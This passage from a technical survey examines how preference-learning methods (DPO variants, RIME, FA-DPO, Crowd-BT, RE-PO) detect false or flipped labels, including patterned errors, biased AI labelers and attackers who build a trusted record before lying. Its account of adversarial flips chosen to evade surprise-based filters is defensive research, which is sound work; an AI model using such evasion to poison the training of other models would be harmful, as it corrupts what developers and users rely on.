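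In the simulations with clear-cut flips, RW-DPO's flags were far more precise than those of similar methods. With 5% or 10% of labels flipped, all on pairs with a reward gap of at least 3.5, 91% of the labels it flagged had been flipped. PLC-DPO and a fit with outlier terms like R3M's caught slightly more of the flips, but only 35% and 19% of their flags, respectively, were correct. The cap on pull may explain the 19%, because with a small λ the fit flags many correct labels, and with a large λ it hardly weakens the false ones.

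The results were less clear for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which trained on 19,852 comparisons with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped at random. The table shows how often each chatbot's replies beat those of a chatbot trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels:

| Flip rate | Ordinary DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
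| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO flagged only 30% to 31% of the flips, with a precision between 24% and 50%. With the settings for this experiment, it only weakened suspicious labels and never reversed them. PLC-DPO achieved nearly the same win rates, although it corrected true and false labels alike in this test. In its own test on a larger model, it ranked flipped labels above unaltered ones. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no flips were added. The win rates therefore show that the training is robust, but they are poor evidence that it identifies false labels.

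### When the reward model has learned from false labels

Every method based on surprise depends on the predictions of a model that may itself have learned from false labels. Suppose an early attack has left the chatbot's reward model 95% confident that the worse of two replies will win, while 95% of honest users prefer the better one. Of the next 100 honest votes, 95 contradict the model. With ε = 0.1 and no allowance for uncertainty, each of those 95 votes has a flip probability of 0.68.

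If the learner reverses every label whose flip probability exceeds one half, it records 100 votes for the worse reply. If it drops them, the remaining five votes all favor the worse reply. In both cases, honest users strengthen the false prediction. If the learner gives the suspicious votes less weight instead, the estimate moves in the right direction, but at less than a third of the ordinary speed. At a confidence of 99.9%, each contradicting vote has less than a hundredth of its ordinary effect. Allowing for posterior variance would help early on. With a variance of 4, the flip probability would be about 0.41, so the learner would keep the honest votes.

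Several experiments point to the same problem. Cheng and colleagues give the reward model a *warm start* by training it, before any feedback arrives, to reward behavior the robot hasn't tried. Without the warm start, a simulated walker trained with 10% false labels scored 688 with the filter and 749 with no protection. With both the filter and the warm start, it scored 909. Results varied a lot across the five runs, so the difference between 688 and 749 may be chance, but the filter clearly needed a reasonable starting point.

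*PLC-DPO* reduces the risk by training on all labels as given for the first part of the run and phasing in corrections afterwards. Without this delay and the rule that holds back uncertain corrections, the average win rate fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, slightly worse than ordinary DPO. In a test with 20% flips, lengthening the delay from 7% to 30% of training hardly changed how well the method ranked the flipped labels, so the shorter delay was probably long enough. But waiting helps only if most of the early labels are true. In an attack that starts with the first vote, the false labels would have full influence during the delay.

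TREND's three models can also share an error, like any ensemble trained on the same false votes. Ghosh and colleagues tried RIME's filter on labels from the vision-language model, with no human answers. The filter brought no significant improvement, because the reward model had learned from the wrong labels and the filter then amplified the model's errors. They concluded that the method needs at least some human feedback to correct the source of the labels.

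## Do detectors still work when mistakes are not random?

Detectors that flag surprising feedback can fail when mistakes follow a pattern, because the reward model can learn the pattern as if it were a preference and then predict the mistakes. How badly they fail depends on the task and the kind of mistake, and some patterned mistakes do less damage than random ones.

### Why random flips are the easy case

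Uniformly random flips affect every comparison with the same probability. They move each win rate toward 50%, but not past it if fewer than half of the labels are false. A reward model with enough data therefore still ranks the options correctly, and most false labels contradict its predictions.

In the running example, a reply that is one point briefer has a reward advantage of 1 and wins 73% of honest votes. Flipping 20% of all labels at random lowers this to 64%, so the learner underestimates the gap but gets its direction right. If the same number of flips all fall on pairs that differ in brevity, and these pairs make up a third of the data, then 60% of the labels in that third are false. The briefer reply now wins only 45% of the votes there, and the learner infers a slight preference for longer replies. About 80% of the votes for the longer reply are false, compared with 36% of the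 votes for the briefer one, but a filter based on surprise would rate the votes for the briefer reply as more suspicious.

Real biases are often weaker and harder to notice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers labelers whose state while rating pushes their answers in one direction on certain prompts. In its example, the bias raises the chance that a labeler prefers one of two evenly matched responses from 50% to 53%. A reward model would fit a reward gap of 0.12 between the two responses, and no single label would look unusual.

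*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random and patterned flips directly. The researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic-HH and flipped labels either at random or according to length, so that shorter replies seemed better. Dr.DPO is a version of DPO designed to withstand false labels. GAPO, the paper's own method, gives less weight to pairs whose fit worsens most when the model's parameters shift slightly. The table shows how often each trained model ranked test pairs correctly:

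| Method | No flips | 20% random | 20% by length | 40% random | 40% by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 57.0% | 52.0% |
| Dr.DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 44.9% |
| GAPO | 66.8% | 64.9% | 58.3% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

Dr.DPO did better than ordinary DPO under random flips, but worse than both DPO and random guessing under length flips. Length is a realistic pattern to test, although the usual bias is in the opposite direction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that people and language models tend to favor longer replies, and that training can greatly amplify a slight bias in the data.

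Randomly swapped labels still do some harm. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for a routine check to detect. But the average gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected replies shrank faster than accuracy. For one model, the gap halved when 16% of the labels were swapped, and for a larger model, it halved at 33%.

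### Eight kinds of patterned error

Li and colleagues ran a broader test with simulated robots. As in the original RIME experiments, a program always chose the clip with the higher true return, and the researchers then flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of its answers. This range is plausible for human labelers, since *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites estimates of 5% to 38%.

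Three tasks involved walking or running: a two-legged walker, a half-cheetah and a four-legged robot. The learner received 1,000 answers for each of the first two and 4,000 for the third. Three more tasks, from a benchmark called Meta-World, used a robot arm to press a button, hammer a nail or sweep an object into a hole. Li and colleagues did five runs per setting and compared uniform flips with these patterns:

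- **Similar clips:** a flip is more likely the closer the two clips are. One version measures the distance between the raw recordings, and another the distance between summaries produced by a neural network called a variational autoencoder (VAE).
- **Feature magnitude:** the chance of a flip depends on how much the clips differ in the size of certain features, such as the torque on the robot's joints.
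- **Small margin:** flips fall on pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal rewards, so the pattern changes as the model learns.
- **Hybrid:** flips fall on pairs that score highly on a mix of small margin and one of the other criteria. There are three versions.
- **Adversarial:** flips fall where the false label would surprise the reward model least. RIME drops or reverses surprising labels, so these are the flips it is least likely to catch.

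The table gives RIME's average return on the walking and running tasks, where the maximum is 1,000:

| Errors | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | Half-cheetah, 10% | Half-cheetah, 30% | Four-legged, 10% | Four-legged, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
| Similar clips, raw | 777 | 517 | 585 | 381 | 443 | 214 |
| Similar clips, VAE | 884 | 663 | 601 | 369 | 402 | 230 |
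| Feature magnitude | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
| Small margin | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
| Hybrid, raw distance | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |
| Hybrid, VAE | 829 | 267 | 569 | 433 | 523 | 150 |
| Hybrid, magnitude | 728 | 338 | 522 | 403 | 478 | 130 |
| Adversarial | 898 | 550 | 565 | 408 | 508 | 85 |

Across all four error rates, patterned errors led to lower returns than uniform ones in 30 of 32 settings for the half-cheetah and 24 of 32 for the four-legged robot, but only 11 of 32 for the walker. On the arm tasks, patterned errors led to lower returns in 49 of 60 settings. The hybrids often reduced returns the most. With 40% errors, the half-cheetah's return averaged 309 under uniform flips and nearly zero under the hybrid with raw distance.

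Some error patterns were much easier to handle than uniform flips. With 40% feature-magnitude errors, RIME's return was 2,907 on the button task and 2,755 on the hammering task, compared with 1,238 and 972 under uniform flips. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can detect these errors because they share an obvious feature. Errors on similar clips can also be mild, because when two clips are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one teaches the reward model little that is false.

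The comparison has two weaknesses. Results varied widely between runs (the four-legged robot's 575 under uniform flips has a standard deviation of 270), so many of the individual differences could be due to chance. The researchers also tried several mixing weights for the magnitude hybrid and reported what they call the optimum for each setting, presumably the most damaging weight, while uniform flips had no such weight to tune.

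### Filtering compared with no filtering

Li and colleagues also tested three methods that don't filter labels: PEBBLE, which RIME builds on; RUNE, which adds a bonus for exploring where the reward models disagree; and SURF, which creates extra labels with its own reward model. They report that RIME was not consistently the best method in 94% of half-cheetah settings, 63% of walker settings and 56% of four-legged robot settings.

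Their final returns give somewhat lower figures. The counts below include uniform flips and every pattern tested with all four methods:

| Task | Settings | PEBBLE beat RIME | At least one of the three beat RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 32 | 19 | 26 |
| Walker | 32 | 11 | 16 |
| Four-legged robot | 32 | 4 | 9 |
| Three arm tasks | 60 | 9 | 15 |

Methods without filtering therefore often did better than RIME, but the last column exaggerates this because it compares RIME with three methods at once. If all four methods were equally good, at least one of the other three would beat RIME in about 75% of settings by chance. A fairer comparison is with PEBBLE alone, which beat RIME in 4 of 24 settings with uniform flips (17%) and 39 of 132 with patterned errors (30%). Filtering therefore still helped more often than not when errors were patterned, but less reliably than with uniform flips.

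On some tasks, the pattern of errors changed which method scored higher. On the hammering task, RIME outscored PEBBLE 2,616 to 1,608 with 20% uniform flips, but PEBBLE outscored RIME 2,129 to 954 with 20% errors from the raw-distance hybrid. Filtering probably hurt performance in the second case, possibly because it removed true labels that contradicted what the model had learned from the false ones.

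### Why a low return does not prove that detection failed

That explanation remains a guess because Li and colleagues don't report how many flipped labels RIME caught, in the main text or the appendices. They called a pattern harder to detect if the robot earned a lower return with it than with uniform flips. But the return can also be lower because the false labels were more harmful, even if the filter caught just as many.

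The researchers chose adversarial errors that the filter should miss, yet on the walker task these errors led to a higher return than uniform flips at all four error rates. By the researchers' criterion, which takes a higher return as a sign of easier detection, the adversarial errors would be easier to detect than uniform flips. More likely, the filter missed them and they did little damage, because a label that differs little from the reward model's prediction also changes the model less.

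Most of the available direct counts of how well detectors find wrong labels cover random flips. Huang and colleagues measured the share of correct labels among those their three-model filter kept, but only with uniform errors. *Learning Where It Matters* tracked 2,000 comparisons with 20% random flips. In the fifth that GAPO weighted least, 30% of the labels were flipped, so flagging that fifth would give 30% precision and 30% recall, while flagging a random fifth would give about 20% for both. The paper warns against using the weights to classify labels as false. It doesn't report the same count for length flips, which would be more informative.

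In another experiment on the walker, Li and colleagues assumed it was known that the errors fell on similar clips, so they left out the most similar pairs and trained the learner on the rest. When they also used the error rate to set how many pairs to leave out, the learner consistently did better than with RIME alone. Without the error rate, training on only the least similar half helped when 30% or 40% of labels were false. Knowing which comparisons are error-prone can therefore be more useful than judging each answer by how surprising it is, but a developer would rarely know this in advance.

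### Language models as labelers

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human labelers, and the models' mistakes aren't uniform either. Li and colleagues asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can interpret images, to compare pictures from two tasks. The learner balances a pole on a cart in one task and uses a robot arm to push a ball into a goal in the other.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform flips at the same rate |
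|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Pole | 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Pole | 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Ball | 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Ball | 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Ball | 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

In the first row, the smallest model was wrong almost half the time, but mostly when comparing pictures in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle. It was right often enough on clearly different pictures for the learner to make progress, whereas uniform flips at the same rate left almost nothing to learn from. The other rows show no consistent advantage for either kind of error, and the larger models had only one run each. On the ball task, some mistakes had nothing to do with similarity. In one picture, the model described a ball that was already in the goal as out of view.

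Other experiments also link labeling errors to similarity between clips. *PRIMT* (2025) compared labels for 200 pairs of clips from the button task with an expert's. Vision-language models were generally more accurate when the clips looked more different, and language models working from text were more accurate when the clips differed more in how events unfolded over time. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested a training loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. The loss helped only slightly, which suggests that ambiguous pairs were a bigger problem than false answers.

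The error rate also depends on how well a model suits the task. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 image pairs per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right more than 70% of the time on every task. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model, reached 90% on two tasks but was less consistent across tasks. All of these models are well behind today's best, so the error rates are probably out of date.

Some language-model errors are easy to detect without a reward model. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a test for position bias in which the judge sees the same two texts in both orders. A judge that picks whichever text comes first both times has contradicted itself. If a developer shuffles the order of every pair, position bias also becomes close to random noise, because position is then unrelated to content. Shuffling does not reduce a bias toward length,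 because the longer text is longer in either position. Correcting that kind of bias requires outside information, such as the smaller set of human labels that *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) combines with a larger set from a language model.

### Learning where the flips occur

FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tries to learn from the data which comparisons are error-prone. It gives each comparison its own flip probability

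ε = σ(ωᵀh + ω₀)

where h describes the pair and training sets the weights ω and ω₀. The description covers the length of the replies, how predictable their text is to the chatbot, and the rewards that the chatbot implies for them. For each of these it includes the average over the two replies and the size of the difference, but not which reply has the higher value.

FA-DPO then puts this ε into the formula for flipped win rates, q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and alternates between training the flip model and training the chatbot. A label with a predicted probability of 50% ordinarily pulls the estimate in its own direction with strength 0.5. The strength falls to 0.4 when ε = 0.1 and to zero when ε = 0.5. When ε = 0.8, it is −0.3, so the label counts as evidence for the opposite answer. The method can therefore reverse an unsurprising label if most labels for that type of comparison seem to be false.

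The researchers tested FA-DPO on fixed datasets with flips that depended on the content of each pair. The table shows how often a one-billion-parameter model ranked unaltered test pairs correctly. In each column, the "best alternative" is the strongest of three other robust methods.

| Dataset | Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
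| | Best alternative | 70.8% | 65.9% | 61.7% | 54.1% |
| | FA-DPO | 73.1% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| HH_Golden | DPO | 98.9% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| | Best alternative | 99.2% | 96.7% | 87.8% | 62.0% |
| | FA-DPO | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

With 40% flips, FA-DPO also reached about 79% on two larger models, compared with 67% and 64% for the best alternatives. Its advantage was sometimes much smaller when the chatbot's replies were compared. On UltraFeedback with 40% flips, FA-DPO's replies beat those of the starting model 69.8% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the next best method.

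The test suited FA-DPO because the flips came from a formula of the same type as its own flip model. The researchers flipped every pair that the formula gave a flip probability of at least 0.8. They made the task harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length features. But in the example they plot, the predicted flip probabilities still explained 87% of the variation in the true ones, so length alone was nearly enough to predict them. The paper shows that flipped and unflipped labels received clearly different predictions, but it doesn't report precision or recall.

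### What FA-DPO must assume

Rearranging the formula for q shows why flips and preferences are hard to separate:

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

The votes determine only the product on the right. If the shorter reply wins 38% of the votes, it could be that 38% of people prefer it and every label is correct, or that 70% prefer it and 80% of the labels are flipped. FA-DPO can distinguish these explanations only by comparing many pairs and assuming that preferences follow the reward model and flips follow the flip model.

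The extended version of *When Human Preferences Flip* proves one result about the chatbot and one about the flip model, and each assumes that the other model is accurate. The chatbot learns the true preferences if the flip probabilities are right and none is exactly 50%. The flip model converges to the right probabilities if the predicted preferences are already correct, the features vary enough, and true preferences stay away from 50%. The last condition is needed because flips on an evenly matched pair don't change its win rate. In practice, FA-DPO relies on a warm-up that fits the flip model to what the chatbot has learned early in training. With 20% flips on HH_Golden, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

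The method also assumes that a flip is equally likely whichever reply is better, which isn't true of the most familiar bias, a preference for longer replies. A labeler who always picks the longer reply is wrong whenever the shorter one is better and never when the longer one is. No single ε describes both cases, so FA-DPO would probably learn at least part of this bias. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) instead trains the chatbot to move away from particular biases, such as a preference for length. But someone must first identify them as biases, and some users may want longer replies.

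### What a fair test would contain

A fair test would use several kinds of error at the same overall rate, including labels flipped uniformly at random, mistakes on similar options, and a one-way bias such as a preference for longer responses. Someone other than the detector's designers should create at least one kind, so that it doesn't match the detector's assumptions.

The researchers should also report precision and recall for each kind of error. Min and colleagues' experiments with length and flattery flips show that this can be done on a fixed dataset. An online test should repeat the measurements during training, because a filter may work at first and fail once the reward model has learned the errors.

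The test should also include the same learner trained without a filter, using the same error patterns and number of answers. If both versions do badly but the filter has caught most of the flips, the remaining errors may be especially harmful, or the filter may have removed too many correct labels. If the filter has caught few flips, detection has failed. Five runs per setting are probably too few to compare the two versions when standard deviations often exceed 100 points, as they did in Li and colleagues' experiments.

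## Can a person's record show that their answers are unreliable?

A long enough record can show that a person's answers are unreliable, especially if it includes pairs with a clear favorite. It is much less useful for explaining why someone consistently disagrees with everyone else, because a liar and an honest person with unusual tastes can leave the same record.

### What several votes from one person reveal

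In the earlier example, 100 anonymous users cast one vote each, reply A won 60 to 40, and nobody could tell from the votes which of four causes produced the split. Suppose each user now votes on ten such pairs, each offering a more accurate reply and a briefer one. If everyone leans slightly toward accuracy, most users will choose the accurate reply about six times. If 80 users click at random and the other 20 always choose accuracy, the 80 will each choose the accurate reply about five times. In the last two cases, 60 users always choose accuracy and 40 always choose brevity, either because an attacker controls the 40 accounts or because their owners like short replies. An analyst could identify the first two causes from these records but couldn't distinguish the attack from the difference in taste.

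Records help because weak evidence from individual votes accumulates. Suppose careful voters choose the better reply 95% of the time and one user in 20 clicks at random. A random clicker is ten times as likely as a careful voter to choose the worse reply, but after one such vote the chance that the user is a random clicker is still only 34%, because careful voters are much more common. A random clicker is about 4,000 times as likely as a careful voter to choose the worse reply in five of ten votes, and a record like that raises the chance above 99%. On pairs where careful voters split 60 to 40, a random clicker is only 1.2 times as likely as a careful voter to split ten votes evenly, so ten votes on close pairs provide almost no evidence of random clicking.

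A person's record also affects how likely a single answer is to be false. If a label contradicts a prediction made with 95% confidence, it is probably true if the person is right 99% of the time, but has a 91% chance of being false if they are right only 64% of the time.

### Estimating rewards and reliabilities together

The statistical method is older than preference learning. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied errors in patient records and estimated how often each observer was wrong without knowing the true answers. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined this idea with the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each person a reliability η, the probability that their label matches the true preference. If a beats b with probability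 p, the probability that this person's label favors a is

ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

This is the earlier formula for flipped labels, with a separate flip rate ε = 1 − η for each person. At η = 0.5 a person's votes don't affect the estimate, and below 0.5 they count as evidence for the opposite answer.

The learner needs the rewards to judge the people, and it needs to know whom to trust to estimate the rewards. Crowd-BT therefore alternates between two steps:

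1. Hold every η fixed and fit the rewards.
2. Hold the rewards fixed and fit every η.

The second step of RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, sets a person's η to the average of w, the probability that a label is correct, over all their labels. Suppose someone starts at η = 0.9 and votes on ten pairs whose favorites each have a 95% chance of winning, but chooses only four of the favorites. Each of those four labels has w = 0.99 and each of the other six has w = 0.32, so η falls to 0.59. This lower η reduces w further for the six surprising labels, and the next two rounds give 0.43 and 0.40 before η settles at 0.39.

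The formula also corrects for difficulty. Someone who chooses the favorite in 55% of votes on 60-to-40 pairs has an estimated η of 0.75, because even a perfectly reliable person would choose it only 60% of the time.

As with a single flip rate, we can't tell from the votes alone who is right. Chen and colleagues therefore start everyone at η = 1, which works if people on average do better than random clicking. Otherwise, they suggest testing people on "gold" pairs with answers from experts. When no expert is available, a pair can count as gold if more than ten people have judged it and at least 90% agree.

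In online learning, the learner can also choose whom to ask. It can ask a question with a well-established answer to test the person, or an open question to learn about the rewards. Crowd-BT balances the two, and in an experiment with real data it reached 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the full labeling cost. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) studies the same problem of spending a limited budget on workers of varying reliability and pairs of varying difficulty.

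Refitting everything after each vote takes a lot of computation. *E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which collects comparisons of emotion in videos, makes a quick provisional update after each comparison and recalculates all the scores jointly once enough new comparisons have come in. A chatbot developer could update its estimates of raters' reliability the same way.

### How long does a record have to be?

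For a quick update, the learner can simply count how often a person agrees with a trusted answer, such as a clear consensus. A Beta distribution suits this because each agreement adds one to its first number and each disagreement adds one to its second. Suppose new users start at Beta(10, 2), as if the learner had already seen ten agreements and two disagreements. Two people then agree with the trusted answer 40% of the time, but one has voted ten times and the other 100 times:

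| Record | Distribution | Mean reliability | Standard deviation | Chance that η exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No votes yet | Beta(10, 2) | 0.83 | 0.10 | over 99% |
| 4 agreements in 10 | Beta(14, 8) | 0.64 | 0.10 | 91% |
| 40 agreements in 100 | Beta(50, 62) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 13% |

After ten votes, the starting assumption still outweighs the evidence, so the person is probably better than a random clicker. If their rate of agreement is the same after 100 votes, they are probably no better than one.

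A learner that treated 40% agreement the same after 10 votes as after 100 would wrongly flag many honest people. If careful users see only pairs that split voters 60 to 40, one in six will agree with the favorite at most 4 times in 10 votes, but fewer than one in 10,000 will agree at most 40 times in 100. Most chatbot users probably vote only a few times, so a developer who ranks them by raw agreement will find mainly newcomers at the bottom.

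### Reliability scores on real annotators

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, a preference dataset with 227 identified annotators. RE-PO estimated reliabilities close to 1 for most annotators, but the distribution had a tail of clearly lower values. The tail remained when the starting reliability varied from 0.80 to 0.99, so it didn't simply reflect the choice of starting value.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, scored the same 227 people and got a mean of only 0.646. Most scores lay between 0.5 and 0.8. Scores below 0.4 came mainly from people who had labeled very few comparisons, as the Beta example would suggest.

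The two sets of scores differ so much partly because they measure different things. RE-PO compares a label with the predictions of a model that trains on the same labels. Huang and colleagues follow Dawid and Skene more closely and judge people by how others answered the same question. They also allow ties, and a person's score is the average of three accuracies: when the first reply is better, when the second is better, and when the two are equal. Someone who always finds the better reply but never declares a tie would score 0.67. An average score of 0.646 therefore doesn't imply that 35% of the labels are wrong.

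On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each of six positions in the list of labels for a comparison as an annotator. They found systematic differences between the positions, for example in how far apart the scores for the two replies were. But different people may have filled the same position, so the range can't show how much individuals differ.

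Both methods generally improved the trained chatbots. The method of Huang and colleagues, RGPO, infers the most probable preference from all the labels on a comparison, drops probable ties, and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable people agree. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for reply length:

| Method | Dataset | Starting model | Ordinary DPO | With reliabilities |
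|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | MultiPref | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RE-PO | MultiPref | Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| RGPO | MultiPref | Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RGPO | MultiPref | Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| RGPO | HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RGPO | HelpSteer2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.3% | 46.4% |

Huang and colleagues also combined RGPO with two other training methods and measured raw win rates and scores on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. RGPO raised 32 of the 36 results, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. Ten of those 15 came from SimPO, which worked badly with HelpSteer2. SimPO alone cut Llama 3's raw win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. Adding RGPO raised it to 25.6%, still below the rate before training.

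It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from knowing who is reliable. RE-PO's largest reported gain came from a dataset without annotator identities, where the method treated all labels as one person's. On MultiPref, RE-PO is compared with ordinary DPO, not with a version that gives everyone the same η. Removing the reliability estimates from RGPO eliminated most of its gain on MultiPref with Llama 3. But those estimates also raised the share of comparisons counted as ties from 12% to 29%, and RGPO discards ties. Part of the benefit may therefore come from dropping contested comparisons rather than from trusting the right people.

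The most direct evidence that such scores can be accurate comes from a controlled test of RE-PO. Cao and colleagues simulated two annotators, one using a dataset's original labels and the other using a copy with more and more added errors. RE-PO's estimates closely followed the true reliability of both. Cao and colleagues also prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the model's predictions are perfectly calibrated and not all at 50%. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could place high confidence in wrong labels, which is also a problem for filters based on surprise.

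### Judging ordinary users by how often they pick the better model

Chatbot users are harder to assess than paid annotators. Each user asks different questions, so usually nobody else judges the same pair of replies, and the developer can't insert questions with known answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose having two models of different strength write the two replies. A user who clicks at random will choose the stronger model's reply half the time, and an attentive user will choose it more often.

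If attentive users choose the stronger model with average probability μ, a user with attentiveness a chooses it with probability

½ + a(μ − ½)

This is the annotator model again, with a = 2η − 1, so an attentiveness of 0.4 corresponds to η = 0.7. With μ = 0.74 and 50 votes, a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model about 37 times and a random clicker about 25 times. Chance typically shifts either count by three or four votes, so 50 votes are enough to separate these two extremes fairly well without reading the replies.

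Cai and Li tested the idea with 400 simulated users who cast 50 votes each. Users followed a reward model when attentive and chose at random otherwise. The researchers kept the 80% of users with the highest inferred attentiveness and trained a chatbot on their votes. The table shows how often the trained chatbot beat the original for three pairs of models. The last column shows the results when users were filtered by their true attentiveness instead.

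| Pair of models | μ | All users | Inferred attentiveness | True attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are equal, the filter has no difference between them to use, so it brings no improvement. In other tests, the gain ranged from one to six points.

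The votes alone don't determine μ and a separately. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or mostly careless with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate μ. An error in that estimate changes every user's inferred attentiveness but not how users rank, as long as μ is the same for all of them.

That last condition is doubtful for a real chatbot. Someone who asks simple questions, which the weaker model answers just as well, will choose between the models almost evenly and look careless. So will someone who likes the shorter replies that a weaker model might write. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account, but their main simulations assume one μ for everyone. The simulated users also follow the paper's user model, so the results don't show how well that model would describe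 real people.

### No separate group of bad annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues found no clear division between reliable and unreliable people in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. Such a division would have made filtering simpler. For each person, the researchers compared how much ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. Most people's ratings varied less within themes, but the degree of inconsistency changed gradually from person to person, with no second peak in the distribution for a distinct group of bad annotators.

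Inconsistency was also common among typical annotators. The median person in PluriHarms gave scores at least 15 points apart to 37% of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, the figure was 56%. One person gave a score of 100 to one wording of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Age, education, politics and other personal traits explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent people were, so a developer couldn't use them to screen annotators in advance.

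When consistency varies continuously, any cutoff separates people who are nearly alike, and the choice of cutoff affects the result. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. According to the paper's main text, removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority judgment on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix's simulation with five voters per prompt, the majority changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and for 11 when only the other half did.

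These figures show that filtering can change the values a dataset reflects as well as its noise, but they don't show that the filtered judgments are better. Prompts on one theme can differ in severity, so a person who separates mild cases from serious ones may look inconsistent, while someone who rates them all very harmful looks consistent. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained reward model. They also studied ratings, not choices between two replies, and choices may be more stable when one reply is clearly better.

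The lack of a clear dividing line is a reason to reduce people's influence gradually instead of banning everyone below a threshold. RE-PO reduces influence gradually, but Cai and Li's filter does not.

### People with minority tastes

Even qualified annotators often hold different values or define the problem differently, as Li, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Judging with Confidence*. The annotator model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that everyone is trying to report the same true preference.

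In the earlier example, 100 users each vote on ten pairs, with 60 always choosing accuracy and 40 always choosing brevity. The model can fit these votes almost perfectly by treating the accurate reply as always better and setting η = 1 for the 60 and η = 0 for the 40. It would then reverse 400 honest votes and make the preference for accuracy look unanimous. The votes fit equally well if the brief reply is always better and the 60 are always wrong. The model favors the majority only because of its starting assumption that most people are reliable.

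The minority usually agrees with the majority on some pairs. If accuracy and brevity conflict in half the pairs, a person who always wants brevity might agree with the majority about half the time. Their estimated reliability is then about 0.5, and the learner ignores all their votes, including those on pairs where everyone agrees. As the rewards move further toward the majority's taste, the minority's votes look increasingly wrong.

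A developer can reduce this problem by checking whether people give the same answer when a question is repeated. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's questions, with at least 20 others in between, so that each person answers 15 to 20 questions twice. In their example, this adds $250 to a labeling budget of $5,000. A person who always prefers brevity would pass, while someone clicking at random would repeat their choice only about half the time. The test wouldn't catch someone who misunderstands the question the same way each time. Cai and Li also note that a chatbot company can't require ordinary users to answer again.

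### Honest until trusted

A dishonest user can also pass a consistency test, and can earn a good record before starting to lie. A long record protects honest people from bad luck, but it also delays the drop in an attacker's estimated reliability. Suppose an attacker begins at Beta(10, 2) and casts 200 honest votes, 180 of which agree with the trusted answers. The mean reliability is then 0.90. If the attacker then lies on every vote and always disagrees with the trusted answer, the mean takes 168 more votes to fall to 0.5.

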